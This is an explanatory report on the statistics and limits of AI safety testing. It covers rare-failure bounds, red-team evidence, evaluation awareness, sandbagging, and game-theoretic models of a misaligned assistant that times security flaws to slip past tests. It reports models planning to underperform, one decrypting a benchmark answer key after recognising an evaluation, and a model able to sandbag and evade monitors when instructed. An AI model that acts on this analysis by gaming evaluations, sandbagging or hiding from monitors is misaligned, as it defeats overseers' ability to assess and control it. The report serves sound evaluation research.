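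A test with no successes is also much less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model fails all ten attempts at a cyber task, its success rate could still be as high as 26% per attempt, and at that rate an attacker with 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The two formulas together imply that testers need about 58 × k attempts, all failures, to claim with 95% confidence that the chance of any success in k attempts is at most 5%. For k = 50, that is roughly 2,900 attempts at a single task.

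### Error bars and comparisons

When a model passes some trials and fails others, the standard tool is the standard error, which measures how far a score would typically move if the testers drew a new set of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts methods from other sciences to language models. For a score s on n independent questions marked right or wrong,

standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n),

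and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. A model that solves 60 of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.9 points, so its interval runs from about 50% to 70%. This formula fails for a score of zero, where it gives an interval of zero width. Testers who have seen no failures need the exact bound or the 3/n rule instead.

Overlapping questions make error bars too narrow as well. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller grouped the questions by passage, the standard error of a model's score roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

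Repeated attempts at the same task overlap in the same way. In AISI's cyber study, each model made 710 attempts, but these covered only 71 tasks. Repeating tasks still removes some noise. In an example where the chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0% to 100%, Miller calculates that a second attempt at each task reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Even unlimited attempts could reduce it by only two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

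Comparisons are more precise if both models attempt the same tasks and the testers analyse the difference on each one. If one model solves 60 of 100 tasks and its successor solves 70, treating the scores as unrelated gives a 95% interval for the improvement of −3 to 23 points, so the improvement might be chance. But if the successor solved every task the first model solved and ten more, the paired interval runs from 4 to 16 points. McNemar's test, which *Physical AI* recommends for matched trials, uses only the tasks on which the two models differ. Here all ten favour the successor. If the models were equally capable, all ten would favour the same model in only about one comparison in 500. Pairing helps less if the models solve quite different tasks. With 25 tasks that only the successor solved and 15 that only its predecessor solved, the interval runs from −2 to 22 points, barely narrower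 than the unpaired one. Testers can use the same method to compare two scaffolds or two prompts with one model.

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions it takes:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V / δ²

In this formula, δ is the smallest difference the testers want to detect, V is the variance of the difference on a single question, and z₁ and z₂ reflect how much they want to avoid false alarms and missed differences. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85. With a plausible V of 1/9, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and detecting half that difference takes four times as many.

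Kaur estimates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. Few safety tests are that large. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would detect that fall 23% of the time. A set of 520 prompts can support a claim that one model's failure rate is below 1%, but it is far too small to show that a new model is safer than the old one.

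Kaur also proposes a template for reporting tests that find no failures. It includes the exact number of trials and failures, what counts as a trial, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between related trials and the upper bound. Developers already have most of these figures. But in a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers for both harmful outputs and trials, and none that described how much the trials overlapped.

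### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Testers can't run enough pass-or-fail trials to measure very rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring how close the model came to failing. Because a model's output varies, a query that produces a refusal in one trial might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 repetitions. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Most of the risk after release comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

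The forecast has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of test queries, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability of each.
2. Take the ten highest and convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of how rare such a query is, such as 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.
4. Extend the line to estimate how dangerous the worst query in 100,000 will be.

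Suppose the worst query in 100 produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, which gives a probability of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly have found nothing.

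The same probabilities give the chance of at least one failure across all uses. When queries differ, the formula for repeated attempts becomes 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is above 99%.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models. They used up to 1,000 queries that asked for harmful information to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other harmful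 answers. A smaller experiment that sampled full responses also gave fairly accurate forecasts.

They also forecast whether a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. When no instruction in the sample had made the harmful option the more likely choice, the forecast for the worst instruction was off by 14 percentage points on average.

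The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the sample, while a popular model answers billions. Each forecast also extends a line fitted to only ten data points, so an unlucky sample can skew it. Most importantly, the method reduces the need for huge samples but still assumes that the sample is representative. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, but attackers change their requests when they see what fails, so a line fitted to last month's queries may not describe next month's.

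### A biology trial that found no significant difference

Trials with people usually have far fewer observations than automated tests. In summer 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

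The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval includes anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

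The trial had low power because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, they calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to a completion rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. Other evidence suggests a modest benefit too. People with AI models did better on four of the five tasks and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. However, the researchers chose the combined analysis only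 after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a registered outcome.

If the combined estimate is right, the trial is good evidence against uplift of more than about 2.6 times on such tasks, for novices like these using the models they had. A developer whose capability threshold was a fivefold increase could cite the trial to support a claim that those models fall below it, but not if the threshold were a doubling, which lies well inside the interval.

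The result is also weak evidence about newer models or more skilled users. The trial began in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended on 22 August. The developers' safety filters were off, which makes the test stricter, but the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with better tools built around a model.

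### What a finding of no breach has to state

When a red team finds no way past a system's safeguards, the number of prompts it sent is weak evidence that they work. Similarly, when a medical study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. For safeguards, the corresponding questions are how skilled the testers were and how many hours they worked.

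A simple model shows why the hours matter. If testers of a given skill find a breach once every T hours on average, at a steady rate, the chance that they find none in h hours is e^(−h/T). Setting this to 5% gives the 3/n rule again, this time in hours, so a clean test of h hours supports only the claim that T is above about h/3. After 300 hours without a breach, T could still be as low as 100 hours. At that rate, an equally skilled attacker who spent 100 hours would succeed about 63% of the time, and one who worked five times as fast would need 20 hours for the same chance. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the rate at which real testers find breaches changes as they learn and eventually run out of ideas.

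Kaur argues that a whole red-team campaign counts as one trial. If an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, those prompts are not independent tests. A second trial requires a different team to start from scratch without knowing what the first team tried.

How strongly one clean campaign supports a safety claim depends on how well the team distinguishes weak safeguards from strong ones. In Kaur's illustrative figures, if a team succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure multiplies the odds that a system is acceptable by nine. If it succeeds against 90% and 85%, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5, because a team that breaks into nearly everything probably failed through bad luck. Developers can estimate the first percentage by giving the team a system with a known weakness, without telling them what it is, and recording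 how often and how quickly they find it. The second percentage is harder to measure because it requires a system that everyone already accepts as safe enough.

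## When the model recognises that it is being tested

Every calculation of how many trials a claim needs assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. That may be false if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Such a model could sandbag (deliberately underperform), for instance to hide an ability that would lead to restrictions.

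In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) reproduce an early case of a model considering sandbagging. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was taking a biology test, and according to the documentation, a high score would prevent its deployment. The model worked out the correct answers, then planned to submit some wrong ones to stay below a 50% threshold. It reconsidered because the situation looked like a test of its ethics, and submitted the correct answers. The score was accurate, but the model had guessed what the testers might be looking for.

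A model may be able to tell a test from real use, say so, and act differently because of it. These are three separate claims that are easy to confuse, and *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for keeping them apart. The evidence that models recognise tests is stronger than the evidence about what they do as a result.

### Whether models can tell

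The simplest way to find out whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Needham and colleagues (2025) had frontier models sort transcripts into tests and real use, the models did so well above chance. It also cites a UK AISI measurement that Anthropic published in a system card (a developer's report on the testing of a new model). When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time.

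Asking a model whether it is being tested can plant the idea, so its answer doesn't prove that it had already noticed. Some researchers therefore look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, for six open-weight models. They used 16 pairs of phrases such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Given one real chat and one test question, the best probe for each model would tell which was which more than 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used probes on 15 models and found that the internal distinction between tests and real use changes predictably with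 model size.

Test questions also differ from chats in format and subject, so a probe may be detecting an exam layout rather than the model's recognition of a test. This distinction may not matter much for a safety assessment because, as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model's behaviour can depend on any systematic difference between tests and use. A model might behave differently because an exam layout triggers different habits or because it is pursuing a goal, and testers who see only the test can't tell which.

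### Whether they say so

Testers usually measure awareness by having a second model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". The rate of such remarks rose for a while. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview on the forum LessWrong, gives 10% to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. In a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. The study also found a large increase after training aimed only at capability.

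A model can also mention being tested less often while getting better at recognising tests. When UK AISI asked, Opus 4.6 was far better than Opus 4.5 at identifying tests, yet it mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Without UK AISI's question, the lower rate would have looked like a decline in the model's ability to recognise tests.

Later models show no steady trend. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the model's May 2026 system card, reports that Opus 4.8 remarked on tests more often than Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos did, although one set of automated audits suggested the opposite. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) reports that Opus 5, released in July, can tell tests from real use when asked but rarely mentions being tested in the more realistic tests.

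These percentages also depend on the scenario. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its response in 60% of cases when fictional scenarios threatened its goals or continued operation. Its rate stayed below 5% on some of the tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026). The two measures also differ, because The Next Web's figure combines recognition and behaviour.

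The grader's instructions can matter even more. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate answers for signs of awareness from 0 to 3 and told it to choose the lower score if unsure. Only about 3% to 6% of the answers from the trained Olmo 3 models scored above zero. When they rescored the same answers on a scale from 0 to 100, between 57% and 67% scored above zero. Percentages from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the graders had the same instructions.

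On either scale, the models did not reliably mention a test on the prompts that the probes rated as most test-like. The correlation between the models' remarks and the internal signal never exceeded 0.19.

### Whether they act on it

Several experiments suggest that models behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The note greatly reduced the measured bias. But a model may treat such a note as a request to be careful, so noticing a test unprompted may have a different effect.

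Apollo Research and OpenAI came closer to answering the second question by changing the models' reasoning itself. Models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned an evaluation. Heidari and colleagues note that awareness of the test may therefore explain some of the improvement the study measured after training models not to scheme (covertly pursue their own goals).

Anthropic tried suppressing the internal representations linked to test awareness in Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's finding that this modestly increased cooperation with misuse and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or that suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere, in which case it would be just as careful with real users.

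Sceptics reply that a model's remarks about being tested may have no effect on its behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), cited by Heidari and colleagues, compared the answers of open-weight reasoning models with and without such remarks, and also inserted remarks into the reasoning. They found a small effect on the answers. But Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that awareness of being tested raised the refusal rate of an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, on the FORTRESS safety benchmark.

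The disagreement may arise because the remarks differ in content. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with FORTRESS requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its boundaries. An average over both kinds of remark could show almost no effect.

The sceptical finding also concerns only what a model writes about being tested, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* reports an experiment on models trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation in computer code, only when tested. The researchers resampled the answers until the reasoning no longer mentioned a test, and the type hints still appeared about half the time. Deleting the remark may therefore leave the behaviour unchanged because the model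 is still acting on what it had already recognised. The experiment was small and the behaviour was planted, but it explains how the sceptics' results and the concern about tests could both be right.

Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Heidari and colleagues cite two cases in which Opus 4.6 failed to find an answer by searching the web, inferred that it was in an evaluation, identified which one, and decrypted the answer key. The benchmark has 1,266 problems, so two false successes hardly affect the average.

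### Why more tests cannot replace realism

Suppose a model has a bad tendency that each test scenario would reveal 10% of the time. Twenty independent scenarios would reveal it at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Now suppose the model recognises 80% of the scenarios as tests and behaves well in those. Each scenario then reveals the tendency only 2% of the time, and twenty of them reveal it at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%.

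In general, if q is the chance that an unrecognised scenario reveals the tendency, r the share of scenarios the model recognises, and n the number of scenarios, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q(1 − r))^n.

To get back to an 88% chance of detection, the testers would need about 104 scenarios. If the model recognised 99% of them, they would need about 2,100. If it recognised all of them, the chance of detection would be zero however many scenarios they ran.

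Even 104 is optimistic, because the formula assumes that recognition is random. If the model recognises scenarios by a style the test's authors share, it will probably recognise most of the 84 new ones too.

Recognition weakens the 3/n rule in the same way. After n clean scenarios, the upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour in real use becomes about 3/(n(1 − r)), where r is the share of scenarios the model recognises as tests. With 300 clean scenarios, testers could normally claim a rate below 1%. If the model recognises 80% of them, they can claim only a rate below 5%, and if it recognises them all, they can claim nothing. In practice, nobody knows r, and testers can detect only some of the recognition from the model's remarks about being tested.

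### The evaluation game

So far, this report has treated the model's tendency to misbehave as fixed. Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to study what happens if the model takes the test into account when choosing how often to misbehave. They don't assume that the model has desires or consciousness. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars had neither, but it detected emissions tests and switched the cars to a cleaner mode.

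The game has two players, an evaluator and an AI that may be misaligned. The evaluator tests one copy of the AI, sees whether it complies or misbehaves, and decides whether to deploy the AI. If the evaluator deploys it, a second copy acts in the real world. Both players get 0 if the AI is not deployed. If it is deployed, the evaluator gets 1 for compliance and −1 for misbehaviour, while a misaligned AI gets 1 for misbehaving. The most important factor is whether a copy can tell if it is being tested or has been deployed.

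In the worked version, a company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and then uses it 10,000 times. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and wants to insert security flaws, and it releases the assistant only if no test reveals one. The same clean result then means very different things:

| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | Chance the tests catch it | Chance that an assistant that passes is misaligned | Flaws in 10,000 uses if released |
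|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts a flaw in 1% of tasks, whatever the setting | over 99.99% | about 1 in 23,000 | 100 |
| Plans ahead but cannot tell tests from use | 63% | 27% | 10 |
| Plans ahead and can always tell | 0% | 50% | 10,000 |

In the middle row, the assistant has to choose one probability p of inserting a flaw, because it can't treat tests and real tasks differently. If honest work after release is worth nothing to it, it maximises

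(1 − p)^1000 × p × 10,000,

which is its chance of passing times the number of flaws it can then insert. The best choice is p = 1/1,001. Ten times as many tests would leave the chance of catching it at about 63%, but would reduce the expected number of flaws after release from ten to one. When the assistant can't recognise the tests, they restrain it even if they fail to catch it.

In the bottom row, the model complies in every test and inserts a flaw in every real task, so passing gives the company no evidence about whether the model is misaligned. Its successes still give a lower bound on its abilities.

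Most real cases lie between these two. Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI that usually sees nothing informative but sometimes sees an unmistakable clue about whether it is being tested. If such clues are common in real use, the AI's best strategy can be to behave well until it sees one. Because the absence of a clue suggests a test, the AI complies in every test, and adding tests makes no difference. If the clues are instead common in tests, the AI may take their absence as a sign of real use and misbehave in the tests that lack them, where it can be caught. Testers who remove every artificial detail from their scenarios may therefore still learn nothing if real use contains evidence that no test can imitate.

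The game also assumes that evaluators notice every flaw. If they mistake some misbehaviour for compliance, a misaligned AI will choose that misbehaviour, however realistic the test is. Kovařík and colleagues describe their models as simplified and warn against reading the numbers as predictions.

### Deployment rules that reward a low score

Developers usually tie a model's permissions and safeguards to its measured capability, rather than making a single decision to release or withhold it. Bergemann and colleagues, who are economists, analyse when such a rule gives a strategic model a reason to sandbag.

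In their model, the right action depends on the situation and is a number θ between 0 and 1. The developer wants the AI to choose θ, while the AI prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. Its capability c is the highest action it can take. After testing the AI, the developer caps its actions, which might represent a limit on spending or tool access. A more capable AI can pass for a less capable one, but not the reverse. If the developer knew c and b, the best cap would be the smaller of c and 1 − b.

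Suppose a weaker AI has capability c = 0.6 and bias b = 0.1, and a stronger one has c = 1 and b = 0.5. Their ideal caps are 0.6 and 0.5 respectively, so the stronger AI gains by sandbagging, since scoring like the weaker one gets it the looser cap. A rule removes this incentive only if the cap never falls as measured capability rises. When bias grows with capability, the developer therefore can't do better than setting one cap for every AI, and the test adds nothing to the decision. When bias shrinks with capability, a higher score leads to a looser cap, so sandbagging only reduces what the AI is permitted to do. The developer then does as well as if it knew the AI's capability and bias.

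Capability thresholds tend to create the first situation, since a high score brings tighter controls. Thresholds can still be useful, because the result applies only to a model that anticipates the rule and prefers fewer restrictions. Many safeguards also restrict users more than the model. But if testers can't rule out that a model is like this, a low score is a poor reason to relax controls on what it can do.

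### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company now has an unreleased model respond in realistic conversation contexts. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's existing tests as tests 99.72% of the time, and the simulated conversations 5.12% of the time. It mistook real conversations for tests 5.38% of the time, so by this measure the simulation was about as convincing as real use.

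The simulation also seems to predict behaviour better than a set of deliberately challenging prompts. In 13 categories where the rate of unwanted behaviour changed substantially between models, the simulation got the direction of change right in 12 and the prompts in 7, according to the accompanying paper. With so few categories, two equally good methods would differ by this much at least 6% of the time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) also shows that outsiders can build informative simulations from public chat records.

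Ordinary conversations rarely contain the situations that worry safety testers most, such as an opportunity to sabotage a company, so testers still have to invent scenarios for them. Adding detail to these scenarios may not be enough to keep a model from recognising the test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that awareness depends more on whether the task itself is plausible than on how realistic the surrounding scenario is. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment environments for such tests, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

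Evidence from actual use avoids the problem of imitating real conditions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. If a model misbehaves only when it has proof that its situation is real, only real use would reveal the problem. But any harm is then real too, so this approach suits small, reversible failures under close monitoring, and it can't support a claim that a model would never do something catastrophic.

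Examining a model's internal states could in principle reveal that it recognises a test even when it never mentions this. Donnelly and colleagues tested whether current methods can do so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, while removing discussion of the test from its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from activations before it appeared, using ten probes and two other families of methods. None predicted it reliably, even though the model relied on conspicuous cues.

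The sign is an imperfect label. The researchers had taught the model about the sign through documents on a fictional family of models. When a prompt told the model that it belonged to this family, but not whether it was being tested, the sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, compared with only 5% of harmful requests from HarmBench and 14.8% of real chats. Donnelly and colleagues therefore mostly tested whether the methods could detect that the model recognised exam questions. Detecting that it recognised a disguised safety test is probably harder.

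Unlike the other remedies, fine-tuning against underperformance can work even if the model knows that it is being tested. It often restored full performance in the experiments with models trained to hide abilities. However, Bergemann and colleagues cite 2026 work in which models resisted reinforcement learning meant to bring out an ability. The method is also much less suitable for propensities, because training a model to behave well in test scenarios may teach it to behave well only in such scenarios.

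Developers and evaluators have started to state these limits in their results. Heidari and colleagues report that an external evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the evaluator couldn't trust the results. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show about GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could sandbag without detection when the company instructed it to do so and evade its monitors. This doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted, but it means that finding nothing suspicious in the model's written reasoning is weak evidence that a low score reflects the model's real ability. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading that reasoning.

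## How to divide a limited testing budget and when to stop

Larger token budgets, better scaffolds, more repetitions and more realistic scenarios can make an assessment more reliable, but no testing budget covers all of them for every danger and every new model. Testers have to decide which dangers to look for first, how far to take each test, and when they know enough to act.

### A model of where to look

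In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) propose a simple mathematical model of this problem. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity, y. For cyber attacks, a low y might mean exploiting a known weakness in an old program, and a high y might mean breaking into a defended network without help.

The testers don't know the AI's true level on this scale, Y. They test at many points and take the highest severity at which the AI succeeds as their estimate, ŷ. Tests above the true level always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

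How close it gets depends on the tests' sensitivity, r(y). If an AI has reached severity y, the tests in a short stretch of the scale around y, of width Δ, detect this with a probability of about r(y)Δ. The estimate ends up at or below y only if every test between y and Y misses. The chance of this is the product of the chances that each short stretch misses:

(1 − r(u₁)Δ) × (1 − r(u₂)Δ) × …

As the stretches get shorter, the product approaches

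F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to Y.

F(y) is the probability that the estimate is no higher than y. Bova and colleagues derive the same formula from a differential equation. y is the highest success only if the test at y succeeds and every test above it fails, so the probability density is f(y) = r(y)F(y). Dividing by F(y) shows that r(y) is the slope of ln F(y), and integrating from y to Y, where F is 1, gives the formula.

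If the AI has crossed a capability threshold T, the testers notice with probability 1 − F(T). The average shortfall, Y minus the mean estimate, is the area under F between 0 and Y. With the same sensitivity k everywhere, these become

chance of noticing = 1 − e^(−k(Y − T))

average shortfall = (1 − e^(−kY)) / k.

Suppose the true level is 10 and the threshold is 8.

| Sensitivity k | Chance of noticing that the AI crossed the threshold | Average shortfall | Chance that every test fails |
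|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 2.0 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 6.3 | 37% |

With k = 0.1, the average estimate is 3.7. The testers would typically estimate that the AI was less than halfway to the threshold when it was already well past it.

### Why effort in one place is not enough

Bova and colleagues use the model to compare ways of spending the budget. In their first illustration, the threshold is 5, the AI gains one unit of severity per period, and one set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other (sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results). When testers notice the crossing, they notice it after an average of 0.5 periods with the more sensitive tests and 1.5 periods with the less sensitive ones. With the less sensitive tests, they miss it in just under 10% of cases.

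They then reduce the sensitivity of both sets to 0.1 above level 6, as if the money for severe tests had run out. The better set now misses the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker one 40%. If the threshold lies above the point where sensitivity drops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time, because even excellent tests below the threshold can't show that an AI has passed it.

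Reversing the sensitivities, so that the sensitive tests start only at level 6, also works badly. A sensitive enough set of severe tests will eventually detect the crossing, but about one period later than even coverage would. Until then, the estimate is far too low, and the developer gets little warning to prepare safeguards.

In another simulation, spending on new tests starts high and then falls under competitive pressure. The estimate becomes more accurate at first because the early money paid for tests ahead of the AI's current level. Then the AI overtakes those tests, and the estimate falls far behind just after the AI crosses the threshold. A good record in earlier years would make this failure harder to predict.

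They advise dividing each period's budget between severe tests and tests near the current estimate. A developer that tests only near the current estimate compounds its errors, because it uses an estimate that was already too low to decide where to test next. One that tests only at a distant threshold can't see the trend and may have set the threshold too high.

Diminishing returns are another reason to split the effort. Suppose the last estimate was 5, the threshold is 8, and the developer's budget allows a total sensitivity of 2, measured as k times the width of the range it covers. If the developer does all its testing between 5 and 7, it has an 86% chance of noticing a rise to 7 but no chance of noticing that the AI has passed 8. If it does all its testing between 8 and 10, it has an 86% chance of noticing the crossing once the AI reaches 10, but would miss the rise to 7. An even split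 gives a 63% chance of noticing each, so halving the effort in either range lowers the chance of detection there by only about a quarter.

Bova and colleagues add that a developer that starts late has to spend more in less time, with less information about where to direct the spending. Even a developer that starts early has to keep adding harder tests. Anthropic began its cyber evaluations with Cybench in February 2025. By the time it assessed Claude Mythos 5, it had added benchmarks that require a model to find previously unknown vulnerabilities.

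### Where the model breaks down

Real abilities don't fit on one scale. A model may write excellent exploits but plan badly over long periods, and another may do the reverse. Bova and colleagues themselves expect the greatest risks to come from combinations of abilities, such as long-term planning with deception. Testers who use a separate scale for each kind of danger would still miss a combination that is worse than its parts. Even within one kind of danger, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another.

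The model also leaves out false positives, which affect a maximum more than an average. Suppose the AI fails 50 tests above its level, but each has a 1% chance of being wrongly recorded as a success, for example because the AI found a loophole. The chance of at least one false success is then 39%, and the most severe one sets the estimate. The estimate can never fall in this model, so the error would remain. Testers should therefore read the transcript of the most severe success first.

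The formula multiplies each test's chance of missing a crossing, so it assumes that the misses are independent. But a broken scaffold can make every test miss the crossing. If there is a 20% chance of such a fault, the chance of noticing a crossing can't exceed 80%, however many tests the developer runs.

An AI that recognises tests and underperforms in them reduces their sensitivity. If it recognises a random 80% of them, a sensitivity of 0.5 falls to 0.1. In the example above, this reduces the chance of noticing the crossing from 63% to 18%. The loss would be worse if the AI underperformed mainly on the most severe tests, where it would have the most reason to.

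Nobody has yet measured r(y) for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues considered measuring it for evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, but concluded that the published results were not enough. The model can show that a gap in coverage is a serious problem, but without a measured r(y), a developer can't use it to calculate how many hours to spend on biology and how many on cyber attacks.

### Cheap tests first

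A developer can save a lot of money by giving every model a quick test and reserving the full test for models that do well on it. Suppose it produces 20 versions of a model in a year, two of them dangerous, and a full test costs 100 times as much as a quick one. If the quick test flags 95% of dangerous versions and 30% of harmless ones, the developer will run about seven full tests instead of 20 and spend just over a third as much.

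Both stages must catch a dangerous version, so their detection rates multiply. If the quick test flags 95% of dangerous versions and the full test catches 80% of those, the two stages together catch 76%. If the quick test flags only 70%, the total falls to 56%, and even a perfect full test would raise it only to 70%. A false alarm in the first stage leads to one unnecessary full test, while a miss means that a dangerous version never gets the full test. The developer should therefore set a low threshold for sending a model on to the full test.

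Righetti argues that a model that fails easy proxy tasks is likely to be safe in the area they test, so these tasks suit the first stage. A model that passes them goes on to agent tasks or a trial with people.

The same reasoning applies to choosing which models to test. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems it expected to match or surpass the best existing ones. This was sensible for an institute with a small staff, though it could miss a specialised model that is mediocre overall but dangerous in one field.

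### When to stop repeating a test

Testers usually run every task the same number of times, set in advance, so tasks the model always solves get as many attempts as tasks whose outcome is in doubt. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* for sequential testing instead, in which testers check results as they arrive and stop according to a rule that suits their purpose.

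Testers have to choose the rule for when to stop before they begin testing. If they compare two equally good models after each of five batches and stop as soon as an ordinary significance test at the 5% level shows a difference, they will report a false difference about 14% of the time.

AISI has published a program called optstop for dividing a testing budget and deciding when to stop. Pilditch explains in *Knowing When to Stop* that it keeps sampling where the results are uncertain. It calculates a credible interval, the range in which the success rate probably lies, and stops once the interval is narrow enough or no longer changes. It combines information across related tasks, so a few attempts at one task also inform the estimates for others.

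*Knowing When to Stop* reports that, in a design with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, the program removed between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts, depending on the setting, and reached equivalent conclusions. That leaves between 60 and 860 of the 2,000 attempts. The benchmarks were public sets of questions, such as mathematics and science problems, so the savings may be smaller on dangerous tasks that a model rarely solves.

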